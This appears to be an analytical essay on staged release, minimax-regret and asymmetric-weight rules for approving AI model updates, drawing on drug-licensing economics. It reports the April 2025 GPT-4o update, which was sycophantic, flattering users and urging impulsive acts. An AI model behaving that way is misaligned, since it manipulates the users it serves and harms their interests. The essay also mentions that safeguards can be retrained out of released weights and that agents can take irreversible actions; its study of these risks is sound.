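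Manski illustrates the reasoning with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which has two treatments. One saves everyone who takes it and the other saves nobody, but no one knows which is which. Although a patient cannot take half of each, a planner can give each treatment to half of the population, and half will survive. A Bayesian planner who maximizes the expected number of survivors gives everyone the treatment that is more likely to work, and may lose the whole population. The Bayesian splits the population only if each additional survivor adds less to welfare than the one before. For example, if welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate, the share of people who get each treatment equals the probability that it is the right one.

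### Manski's proposal for drugs

Manski suggests recalculating the share for each new group of patients as evidence narrows the range. In one hypothetical example, patients with a life-threatening disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the old treatment. The planner knows nothing about the new drug at first, but each year observes how many of the first patients to take it are still alive.

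| Years since launch | Possible average years lived on the new drug | Share of new patients who get it | Maximum regret, in years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 |

In the first year, 10% of patients on the new drug die, compared with 20% on the old treatment, yet the share of patients given the new drug then drops slightly. This is because Manski's planner initially allowed for the possibility that the drug would save everyone, which the first deaths rule out. The planner also doesn't assume that a good first year predicts good later ones.

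The process can also favor an inferior treatment for a long time. In another of Manski's examples, a treatment for a chronic disease slightly improves health, but not enough to justify its price. The planner gives it to between 30% and 74% of each year's new patients for 18 years before learning this.

The FDA currently makes a yes-or-no decision after three phases of trials. Manski argues that wrongful rejections are often permanent, because people stop using a rejected drug and so produce no more evidence about it. He proposes that the FDA grant limited licenses during the final phase. A license would let the firm sell a limited quantity for a fixed period, such as a year. The firm would then report its latest trial results, and the FDA would set a new limit.

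To do this, the FDA would have to require trials long enough to measure outcomes such as heart attacks, not just substitutes such as cholesterol levels. It would also have to monitor sales. An expert board would judge how good or bad the drug could still be, and the FDA would use a stated measure of welfare to calculate the sales limit. When the trial ended, the FDA would decide whether to allow unlimited sales, and it could still withdraw the drug later.

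Manski calls these changes relatively modest, but they would not provide all the benefits expected from the formula. The FDA would control how much of the drug a firm sold, but doctors, insurers and patients would decide who took it. People who chose the drug might differ from those who did not, so their results would be less informative than those of a randomized trial. In later slides on the National Academies website, Manski describes the scheme as "second-best".

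The blog Healthcare Economist objects that limiting sales of a beneficial drug would be hard to justify, and asks why anyone should sell a potentially harmful one at all. But the licenses are for drugs that nobody yet knows to be beneficial or harmful. The blog's practical objections are harder to answer. Insurers might not pay until full approval, which would keep use well below the limit, and longer trials would make drug development more expensive. Manski conjectures that early sales would make longer trials acceptable to firms and patients, but he does not examine how the scheme would affect which drugs firms develop.

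A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can avoid some of these problems because it can choose users at random, set the exact share who get the update, and often see results within days. If a month of use narrowed the assistant update's range to between 55% and 75%, the share would rise from 60% to 75%, and the maximum regret would fall from 0.12 to under 0.04.

### A share that rises with the strength of evidence

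Manski assumes groups of patients so large that chance doesn't affect the results. When a test has sampling error but measures the right thing, an approver who minimizes maximum expected regret releases the update to everyone or to nobody. Kitagawa and colleagues object that this makes the decision too sensitive to chance. Under the empirical success rule, for example, everyone gets a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, but no one would get it if one of those successes had been a failure.

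Under their squared-regret measure, a loss twice as large counts four times as much, so a moderate loss for certain can be better than a gamble between a large loss and none. Suppose an update will either raise or lower welfare by one point, and the probability that it raises it is *p*. Releasing it to a share *d* of users gives an average squared regret of

*p* × (1 − *d*)² + (1 − *p*) × *d*²,

which is lowest when *d* equals *p*. The approver therefore gives the update to 80% of users if it has an 80% chance of being good.

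To avoid relying on a chosen prior, Kitagawa and colleagues look for the pair of effects that makes the approver's problem hardest. In the normal model, the pair is a gain and a loss of 1.23 standard errors, each with a probability of one half. Let *t* be the measured gain divided by its standard error. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the update is good, which is also the share of users who should get it:

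share = exp(2 × 1.23 × *t*) / (1 + exp(2 × 1.23 × *t*)).

This is a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from near zero to near one. The next table shows the curve applied to the 600-request test, with a standard error of about two points.

| Measured gain in points | *t* | Share of users who get the update |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 1 | 92% |
| 4 | 2 | 99% |

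For the treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures, the formula gives a share of 54%. Changing one success to a failure lowers it to 46%.

An approver who uses the logistic rule gives up some welfare on average to avoid the worst outcomes. If the true gain is one standard error, the empirical success rule misses all of it in 16% of samples, while the logistic rule misses more than 95% of it in only 1.4% of samples. But the logistic rule's average loss is 21% of the gain, compared with 16% for the empirical success rule.

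The share of users who get the update moves closer to one half if the people in the test may differ from those who will use it, as Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023) show in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*. Even without that doubt, the formula gives the update to half of all users when the measured gain is zero. This makes sense only if the possible harms are no larger than the possible gains, so the formula is unsuitable for an update that might cause a catastrophe.

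### The value of learning before committing

Neither formula accounts for what the approver might learn from the first users. Economists began to put a value on such learning with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). The paper is about whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore, when people might later learn more about what it was worth.

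The same approach applies to an update that users will have for two periods. Suppose the update is equally likely to be worth +30 or −50 per period if everyone has it, and the approver will learn which after any number of people have used it for one period. The approver can then withdraw the update if it is bad or release it to everyone if it is good.

| Plan | Expected value in period 1 | Expected value in period 2 | Total |
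|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone, with no recall | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Release to everyone, and recall if bad | −10 | +15 | +5 |
| Release to 10%, then decide | −1 | +15 | +14 |

The average update of this kind is harmful, so an approver who ignored the chance to learn would reject it. A full release is worthwhile because the approver can recall the update, so the second period brings either a gain of 30 or nothing. The pilot provides the same information with a tenth of the initial expected harm.

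Manski's formula would instead give the update to 37.5% of users in the first period. With a 10% pilot, the approver would miss a gain of 27 in that period if the update is good, and lose only 5 if it is bad. Manski's rule treats each group of users as well as possible without sacrificing their welfare for later groups. He notes that it may not be the best rule for all groups together. The gain that most users miss during a small pilot matters much less if a period lasts a day than if it lasts a year.

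In Arrow and Fisher's model, nobody can reverse the development, and the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Suppose an update has a 70% chance of being good, the approver cannot recall it once it is released, and laboratory research will show after one period whether it is good. Releasing it now is worth 6 per period, or 12 over two periods. Waiting is worth nothing in the first period and 0.7 × 30 = 21 in the second. An approver who forgot that the research was coming would value waiting at 6 and release the update too soon. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the difference between these two valuations of waiting, here 21 − 6 = 15.

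Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the value of waiting does not rule out irreversible actions. If the research would take ten more periods, for instance, the approver might do better to release the update now. The OECD adds that waiting has this value only if the approver has a real opportunity to learn in the meantime.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimate the size of this effect in a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn had been found in a remote part of Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to create a perennial crop. The expected future benefits of developing land like this were about $3.1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. The chance of learning more still added $0.33 billion to the value of leaving the land alone in the first period.

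The case for a pilot is stronger when the information can come only from using the updated model. Fisher and Hanemann compare drilling for oil, where exploratory wells show how much oil there is, with studying the medicinal value of wild plants, which does not require clearing their habitat. Similarly, laboratory tests may show whether an AI model can write working malware, but they are less likely to show whether people enjoy talking to it for the wrong reasons.

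A pilot also has to be large enough to be informative. If the 10% pilot had only a 40% chance of revealing whether the update was good, its value would be −1 + 0.4 × 15 = 5, the same as a full release with recall. If the chance were smaller, the full release would be better. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) studies cases in which a larger development is more likely to produce information. It finds that partial development is often best, whereas Arrow and Fisher's model leads to full development or none.

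Delay can also be costly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, subtracts the cost of entering a market late from the value of waiting or running a pilot. In the two-period example, the pilot is worth 9 more than a full release, so a developer who expected to lose more than 9 to competitors by running the pilot would release the update to everyone.

### When a small release can do great harm

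The pilot is worth +14 only if giving the update to a tenth of users limits the harm to a tenth. If a bad update would instead cause the full, irreversible 50 of harm during the pilot, the first period has an expected value of 1.5 − 25 = −23.5. The pilot's total value then falls to −8.5, which is worse than rejecting the update. If a full release would also cause only 50 of harm in total, it would still be worth +5, because the approver would take the same risk for ten times the initial benefit. If a full release could cause more than 60 of harm, rejection would be the best of the three options.

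An AI system that helps one person make a biological weapon could do this kind of harm, as could an agent with access to a bank's payments. Releasing the update to fewer users does not reduce the damage that one of them can do. The developer may reduce the risk more by limiting what the system can do, for example by letting an agent draft payments but not send them. Lonkar, whose rule includes limits of this kind, warns that restoring an agent's old configuration cannot reverse its actions in the outside world. The developer may be unable to recall emails the agent sent or recover files it deleted, even if the update can be withdrawn in minutes.

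Harm that appears late makes a pilot misleading. If a bad update looked harmless for the whole first period, the approver in the two-period example would release it to everyone. The pilot would have an expected value of −1 and the full release −10, for a total of −11. A two-week test may miss harm that develops as users come to depend on an assistant, or as programmers gradually stop checking its code. Manski wants longer drug trials for the same reason.

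Published weights can't be taken back, so any staged approval must happen before they are released. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing research papers and the model's general design first, then letting people use the model through the developer's servers, and releasing the weights last. The developer can then learn from how people use the model and still decide not to release the weights. However, people who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so safe use on the developer's servers is only partial evidence that releasing the weights would be safe.

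### Treating similar users differently

Partial release gives people with the same needs different versions. In medicine, critics may say this violates "equal treatment of equals". Manski replies that random assignment gives everyone the same chance of getting each treatment, although they end up with different ones. He points out that societies already accept lotteries for jury service and immigration visas, and that the United States used one for the Vietnam draft. Medical ethics also allows randomized trials when nobody knows which treatment is better, and his rule splits patients only in that situation.

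A staged release is harder to defend as fair when the developer doesn't choose users at random. If paying customers get safer versions first, or free users test the risky ones, people don't have equal chances. Patients in a medical trial also normally agree to take part, whereas users of an AI product may not know they are in an experiment. These concerns matter less when the pilot is short, the possible harm is small and everyone gets the better version soon after.

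### How developers roll out AI products

In what software engineers call a "canary" release, the developer sends a small share of traffic to the new version, compares its results with the old version's, and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. The developer needs about 3,300 scored requests for each version to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 57%, with a 5% significance level and 80% power. A popular assistant can quickly get that many requests from 1% of its traffic, but scoring the answers correctly is harder.

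In May 2025, OpenAI described how it tests new models. Staff first run a model on sets of test questions about subjects such as math and coding, and treat the results as a proxy for its usefulness. Experts then talk to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. These users seemed to like the GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew, according to a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes.

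In April 2026, Anthropic described three changes that had made its coding assistant, Claude Code, worse. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither the company's internal tests nor its employees' own use had caught any of them. One change was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) writes that tests before release showed no decline, so Anthropic introduced the instruction on April 16. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

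According to the same blogger, the problems took a month to detect because the three changes reached different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Gradual releases can add to this confusion when they overlap, unless the developer keeps a randomly chosen comparison group for each change.

Developers can also pick specific users to receive a release first. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was limiting its new Mythos model to a select group of large firms. Anthropic said this was to guard against the risks of the model's hacking abilities, while competitors suggested that the company lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Both explanations could be true, and a limited release alone does not show that a developer is being cautious.

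*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyzes this release as a game between a defender, who repairs software, and an adversary, who attacks it. A public release gives the new model to both. An early release to the defender leaves the adversary with the previous model, so the defender can begin distributing repairs before the adversary is ready to attack. In the paper's simulations of the Mythos release, early access for the defender was the best choice at every cost examined. The best head start was 12 rounds of the game in one version and 24 in another. Assigning early access at random would have removed this advantage, because some of the first users could have been attackers.

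## How much more a harmful update should count than a missed improvement

How strong the evidence must be before an approver widens a staged release depends on how much worse it is to lose a good answer the system already gives than to miss out on a new one. A minimax-regret approver treats the two as equally bad, while someone who insists on a 5% significance test acts as if the loss were much worse.

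Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, puts these attitudes on one scale. He multiplies Type I regret, the expected loss from approving an inferior update, by a weight *K*. Type II regret, the expected loss from rejecting a superior one, keeps a weight of 1. The approver then looks for the rule with the smallest value of

the larger of (*K* × largest Type I regret) and (largest Type II regret).

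If *K* is 1, this is ordinary minimax regret. If *K* is 3, losing one good answer by approving a bad update counts as much as missing three by rejecting a good update.

As in ordinary minimax regret, the best threshold makes the two maximums equal, but here the first one is multiplied by *K*. Opocher gives the formulas for a normally distributed estimate with standard error σ. If the approver requires an estimated gain of at least *T* standard errors,

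largest Type I regret = σ × maximum over *h* of *h* × Φ(−*h* − *T*),

largest Type II regret = σ × maximum over *h* of *h* × Φ(*T* − *h*),

where *h* is the size of the true effect in standard errors.

### The weight behind a 5% test

A one-sided 5% test sets *T* at 1.645. Its largest Type II regret is about 0.84σ, and its largest Type I regret is about 0.008σ. The largest Type I regret occurs when the update is worse by about 0.41σ, and the approver releases such an update about 2% of the time. In the worst case for Type II regret, the improvement is about 3.5 times as large as that harm, and the approver is 29 times as likely to miss it as to release the harmful update. So the weighted maximums are equal only if *K* is about 102.

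The next table gives the best threshold for other weights. Its last column applies them to the 600-request test, which has a standard error of about two points.

| Weight on harm (*K*) | Required estimate | Significance level | Gain needed in the 600-request test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0 | 50% | any |
| 2 | 0.26σ | 40% | 0.5 points |
| 3 | 0.41σ | 34% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 0.85σ | 20% | 1.7 points |
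| 19 | 1.08σ | 14% | 2.2 points |
| 102 | 1.645σ | 5% | 3.3 points |
| 970 | 2.33σ | 1% | 4.7 points |

Textbooks often give a much smaller factor for the 5% test. They assume that every Type I error loses *K* points and every Type II error loses one, however much the versions differ. The expected loss is then highest for updates that are almost exactly as good as the old version. A test with significance level α approves a barely inferior update with probability α and rejects a barely superior one with probability 1 − α. The expected losses are equal when *K* × α = 1 − α, so a 5% level corresponds to a *K* of 19.

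That calculation is correct for someone who cares only about how often errors happen. But a mistake about two nearly identical versions hardly affects users, so these cases hardly count once errors are weighted by the size of the loss. An approver who thought losing a good answer was 19 times as bad as failing to gain one would use a 14% test.

The weight can be smaller when the possible effects are known. In an example from *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019), patients lose two-thirds of a year of life if doctors wrongly adopt a new treatment and four years if they wrongly keep the old one. A conventional test has a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, so its maximum regret is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates reduces this to 0.2 years. The conventional test is the better of the two only if a year lost to the new treatment counts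 more than six times as much as a year lost to the old one.

### How a small weight can reverse a verdict

Without test data, even a modest weight on harm can change the decision. In the assistant example, approving the update could lose 0.20, and keeping the old version could forgo 0.30. Once the weight *K* exceeds 1.5, the weighted loss, 0.20 × *K*, is larger than 0.30. An approver who must decide for all users at once then keeps the old version.

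If partial release is possible, the share of users who get the update falls gradually. It is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 × *K*),

which gives 60% for a *K* of 1, 43% for a *K* of 2 and 1.4% for a *K* of 102.

The choice of weight matters less when the test is larger. For a given *K*, the required gain is a fixed number of standard errors, so it shrinks as the test grows. With 60,000 requests instead of 600, an approver with a *K* of 102 needs a measured gain of about a third of a point. People who disagree about *K* may therefore find it easier to agree on a larger test than on a value for *K*.

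### What could justify a large weight

People often feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average coefficient of 1.955. Weighting harm by that coefficient leads to a test at the 40% significance level. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) concludes that loss aversion cannot easily explain conventional significance levels, and instead looks for an explanation in the incentives of the people who submit proposals.

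Loss aversion is also an unreliable guide because it depends on how someone describes the choice. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble, but only 22% chose the same program when told that 400 people would die under it. A developer could present the old version's mistakes as losses that the update would prevent, and a loss-averse approver might then release the update.

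A duty not to cause harm is a better reason for a weight above 1. Many people think injuring someone is worse than failing to help, even if the victim ends up equally badly off. But a developer that holds back an improvement is still supplying the old version's wrong answers, so it isn't merely failing to help. The duty also doesn't imply any particular weight, and it is hard to see why it would justify one as high as 102.

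*K* also doesn't protect the individuals whom such a duty is supposed to protect. Suppose an update raises the assistant's success rate from 60% to 70% by correcting 15 answers per hundred and spoiling 5. The update is better on average, so approving it is not an error, and *K* has no effect however large it is. An approver who thinks spoiled answers matter more should change the welfare measure. If each spoiled answer counts three times as much as a corrected one, the gains and losses cancel out.

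Loss of public trust is different because it is part of the damage a bad release does. Suppose a bad update would also drive away users, and the approver considers this as bad as losing another 10 good answers per hundred requests. The possible loss from approving rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the same as the possible loss from refusing. If the approver then sets *K* at 1.5 to allow for lost trust, the 0.30 becomes 0.45, and the approver has counted the same damage twice.

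Catastrophic outcomes belong in the estimate of harm for the same reason. Regret is already proportional to the size of the loss, so a disaster a thousand times as bad counts a thousand times as much even when *K* is 1. To check for double counting, an approver can imagine a harmful release and a missed improvement whose consequences are equally bad, including lost trust and every other effect. A *K* above 1 is justified only if the approver still has a reason to prefer the missed improvement.

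Strict thresholds can also make sense without extra weight on harm if the approver can test again. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) analyzes an approver who can approve, reject or pay for a second test. The minimax-regret rule is to approve if the estimate is far enough above zero, reject if it is equally far below, and test again in between. The middle range widens as the second test gets cheaper.

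In this model, a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the usual two-sided 5% standard, is best if an equally precise second test costs 0.15% of a standard error. For the 600-request test, that equals three good answers per 100,000 requests. If the assistant will handle 100 million requests, another test should cost no more than 3,000 good answers are worth. Software tests may well be that cheap. However, the model leaves out the benefits that users miss while they wait. It also supports caution about both approving the update and permanently rejecting it, because the approver needs equally strong evidence for either decision.

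### When the possible harm is enormous

A minimax-regret approver refuses an update if the possible harm is large enough, even if *K* is 1. In the assistant example without data, a possible loss above 0.30 is enough.

Testing solves the problem for harms that are easy to detect. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that the thresholds in their model do not depend on the largest effect the approver considers possible, as long as that effect is at least 0.76 standard errors. The largest harms are the easiest to detect, as they are under the empirical success rule.

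Even an enormous harm can escape detection if it is rare. Suppose the update is usually as good as the old version, but a share *q* of requests leads to a catastrophe as bad as losing *H* good answers.

1. The average loss is *q* × *H* per request.
2. A test of *n* requests contains no catastrophe with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
3. If the approver releases the update after a clean test, expected regret is *q* × *H* × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.
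4. This is highest when *q* is about 1/*n*, where it is about 0.37 × *H*/*n*.

If *H* is one million and the test has 600 requests, the largest expected regret is about 613 good answers per request. Refusing the update forgoes at most 0.30, so a minimax-regret approver refuses even after a clean test. About 1.2 million clean requests would make the two figures equal. If the approver also set *K* at 102 because catastrophes are so bad, the requirement would rise to about 125 million.

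If *H* has no upper limit, no test is large enough, and the approver refuses whatever the results, as a maximin approver would. If both the harms and the benefits that tests cannot reveal are unlimited, every rule has infinite maximum regret and the criterion gives no guidance. Bostrom and Ord, writing about technologies that would raise human intelligence, give an example of benefits that could not be foreseen. They imagine a tribe of early human ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people, with no way to foresee literature or science.

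Whoever sets the upper limit on harm may therefore decide the outcome. Someone proposing an update has a motive to set the limit low, and an opponent can block any update by setting it high enough. The developer's legal liability is a poor substitute for this limit, because a company can't pay more than it has, and the victims of a biological weapon might never have used its product.

The limit combines two judgments that different people should make. Specialists can estimate how many people a misused model could kill. A public body accountable to everyone at risk has a better claim than the developer to decide how many useful answers would make up for a death, because that is a question of values. Governments already make such judgments. In a medical example, Epanomeritakis and Viviano use the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death. The public body should publish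 its figures before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

Approvers can also report the weight on harm at which their verdict would change. Epanomeritakis and Viviano similarly recommend publishing the cost at which a second test stops being worthwhile, so that readers can compare it with their own estimates. An update that gains three points in the 600-request test fails the 5% test, but anyone whose *K* is below about 66 should approve it. In the example with rare catastrophes, 600 clean requests justify release only if the worst catastrophe is no worse than losing about 490 good answers, so the test was too small for anyone who thinks a death could result.

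### The harm done by refusing

Rejecting a good update also hurts people. If an AI medical assistant misses a dangerous drug interaction that a rejected update would have caught, the patient suffers as much as one harmed by a bad update. A developer can sometimes identify these people by running both versions on the same requests and finding the users who got a wrong answer from the old version but would have got a right one from the new.

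Approvers may still give such losses too little weight because of status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the first group's service at a higher price.

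Bostrom and Ord propose a "reversal test" to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think it would, they should explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Few levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did.

Suppose an update makes the assistant refuse fewer medical questions, and the approver thinks this would do more harm than good. They should ask whether users would be better off if the assistant refused more. If so, they should propose that change, and if not, they need a reason to think the current refusal rate is about right.

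The approver may have a good reason to keep the assistant's present behavior. The developer may have tried many rates of a behavior and kept the best, or users may have built their work around how the assistant behaves now. The approver may also think that a small change could bring large losses and only small gains. Bostrom and Ord accept this last reason in principle, but point out that uncertainty alone does not favor the status quo, since results can also be better than expected.

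They add a "double reversal test" for people who rely on such reasons. In an AI version, a fault in a search tool is about to lower the assistant's success rate from 60% to 50%, and the developer can release an update that raises it by ten percentage points. Most approvers would release the update to keep the rate at 60%. Later, the search company repairs the fault and the rate rises to 70%. If the approver would not withdraw the update to return to 60%, they apparently think the assistant is better with it, which is a strong reason to release the update even if the fault never occurs. The comparison is fair only if the approver disregards what they learned about the update during the fault, since nobody has that information before a first release.

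Critics doubt how much these tests can establish. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* argues that a preference for leaving things alone may contain useful knowledge even when people cannot explain it. The reversal test also requires a quantity that can go up or down, but retraining a model changes many behaviors at once, so there may be no opposite change to consider. Most arbitrary changes to a carefully tuned system probably do make it worse.

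A simpler reversal, which needs no such quantity, is to imagine that the update was already in use and someone proposed replacing it with the old version. An approver with a *K* of 102 would then require evidence at the 5% level that the old version was better. Whenever the measured difference is less than 1.645 standard errors in either direction, this approver keeps whichever version is already in use. For example, if the update gained two points in the 600-request test, they would reject it, but they would keep it if it were already in use.

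An approver who cares only about results needs a reason for treating the same two versions so differently. Losses from switching are not enough if the approver has already subtracted them from the update's welfare. Long experience with the old version is a better reason, because it may have ruled out rare failures that the update could still have. That justifies assuming a wider range of possible harm for the update, but the old version would lose this advantage if the update had been in use for as long.

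## What to approve when tests may not reflect real use

Long use can reveal failures that tests miss, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger, and urged them to act impulsively. Staff changed the model's instructions late Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

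### Why OpenAI approved the update

On May 2, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how the update passed review. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

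Before OpenAI launched the update, offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, but no launch test measured it.

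The company had to decide whether a few subjective remarks justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Before that, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also said it would act on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, such as testers' impressions, even when user tests look good. It plans to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

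### What each position would have advised

A maximin approver would have kept the old version because the update might have been worse. That would have been the right decision, but the same reasoning would have blocked OpenAI's earlier updates to GPT-4o, regardless of their test results.

An approver who required statistical proof would probably have released the update. OpenAI did not say how many people took part in its user tests, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, so a test on even a tiny share of them could have established a small gain in ratings. A non-inferiority test for sycophancy might have caught the problem, but only if someone had included one. A minimax-regret approver who took the ratings at face value would also have released the update, since any measured gain is enough for approval under that rule.

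An approver who uses expected value would have counted the testers' doubts as evidence. Suppose that 10% of updates with equally good measurements are harmful, and that testers express doubts about 60% of the harmful ones and 15% of the others. Their doubts raise the probability of harm from 10% to 31%. The approver should still release the update if a harmful one would hurt users twice as much as a good one would help them, but not if it would hurt them three times as much.

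The same figures show a possible drawback of OpenAI's new commitment. Out of 1,000 updates with good measurements, blocking every one that testers doubted would stop 60 harmful updates but also 135 good ones. However, a block can be temporary. The testers' doubts were a reason to investigate, and a few days spent measuring sycophancy might have resolved them.

Staged approval would have limited the harm only if someone had noticed the problem at an early stage. The user test was already a small release, and its ratings looked good. A slower release would have helped if staff had also read the first users' complaints.

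Adding more users to the test would not have solved the problem, because the ratings measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave a range of possible effects.

### How far off a test can be before the best rule changes

Let τ be the update's effect under test conditions and θ its effect in real use. The test gives a normally distributed estimate of τ with standard error σ. The approver knows only that θ lies within *k* of τ.

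Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, studied this kind of problem for experiments whose participants may not follow the treatment they are given, or may differ from the people who will get it later. He warned that even large samples can then mislead. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, extended his solution to tests with several measurements. Montiel Olea and colleagues then found that the solution is often not the only one. The answer depends on whether *k* is above or below

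√(π/2) × σ ≈ 1.25σ.

If *k* is below this threshold, the empirical success rule is the only minimax-regret rule, so the approver can act as if the test were accurate. If *k* is above it, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, and all of them sometimes call for randomizing the verdict or, equivalently, releasing the update to only some users. This excludes rules under which a better test result can turn an approval into a rejection. In the 600-request test, σ is about two points, so the threshold for *k* is about 2.5 points.

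The threshold comes from comparing two kinds of error:

1. Suppose τ is zero. The true effect could be a gain of *k* or a loss of *k*, and the test results would look the same in both cases.
2. Let *p* be the average share of users who get the update when τ is zero. Regret is *k* × (1 − *p*) if the update is good and *k* × *p* if it is bad. The larger of these is at least *k*/2, so no rule can have a lower maximum regret, however large the test.
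3. The empirical success rule approves half the time when τ is zero, so its regret there is exactly *k*/2. The question is whether it does worse in other states.
4. Suppose the update does slightly worse than the old version under test conditions, by an amount *x*. It could still be better in real use by *k* − *x*. The rule rejects it with probability Φ(*x*/σ), so expected regret is (*k* − *x*) × Φ(*x*/σ).
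5. As *x* rises from zero, the possible loss shrinks but the rule makes the mistake more often. The second effect is stronger if *k* is above √(π/2) × σ, and regret then rises above *k*/2.

The next table shows regret, in good answers lost per hundred requests, if the assistant's test could be off by up to two points.

| Test requests | Standard error in points | Largest regret of the empirical success rule | Lowest possible largest regret |
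|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 9,600 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

After about 940 requests, more data of the same kind cannot reduce the lowest possible figure, and the empirical success rule soon gets worse. With 60,000 requests, an update that loses 0.3 points under test conditions fails 93% of the time, although it might gain 1.7 points in real use. With a smaller test, it would pass by chance more often. Yata explains that a precise test makes the approver's verdict too predictable, so in some states the approver is almost certain to make a serious mistake.

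Yata's rule avoids this. The approver adds random noise to the test result until its standard error reaches about 0.8 × *k*, then approves the change if the total is above zero. When *k* is two points, an approver who has tested 60,000 requests acts on a result as noisy as one from 940. The extra requests make the estimate of τ more precise but don't reduce the remaining doubt, which is about the gap between τ and θ.

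### Choosing among the minimax-regret rules

Montiel Olea and colleagues propose a rule that releases the update to nobody if the measured gain is below −ρ and to everybody if it is above ρ. Between those points, the share of users rises in a straight line. The cut-off ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = *k* × (1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)).

With 2,400 requests and a *k* of two points, ρ is about 1.88 points. The table compares this straight-line rule with Yata's and treats the probability of approval as a share of users.

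| Measured gain in points | Share under the straight-line rule | Share under Yata's rule |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 5% |
| −1 | 23% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 79% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% |

Both rules have the same maximum regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the straight line because officials may not want to treat similar people differently. Within a broad class of minimax-regret rules, the straight line leads to partial release over the narrowest range of results. Since ρ is always below *k*, everyone gets the update whenever the measured gain is larger than the test's possible error.

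The straight-line rule also does better than Yata's rule away from the worst case. If the update's true gain under test conditions is two points, the straight-line rule's largest expected regret is 0.36 points, compared with 0.42 for Yata's. As the test grows, the straight-line rule's shares approach those of Manski's formula for partial release.

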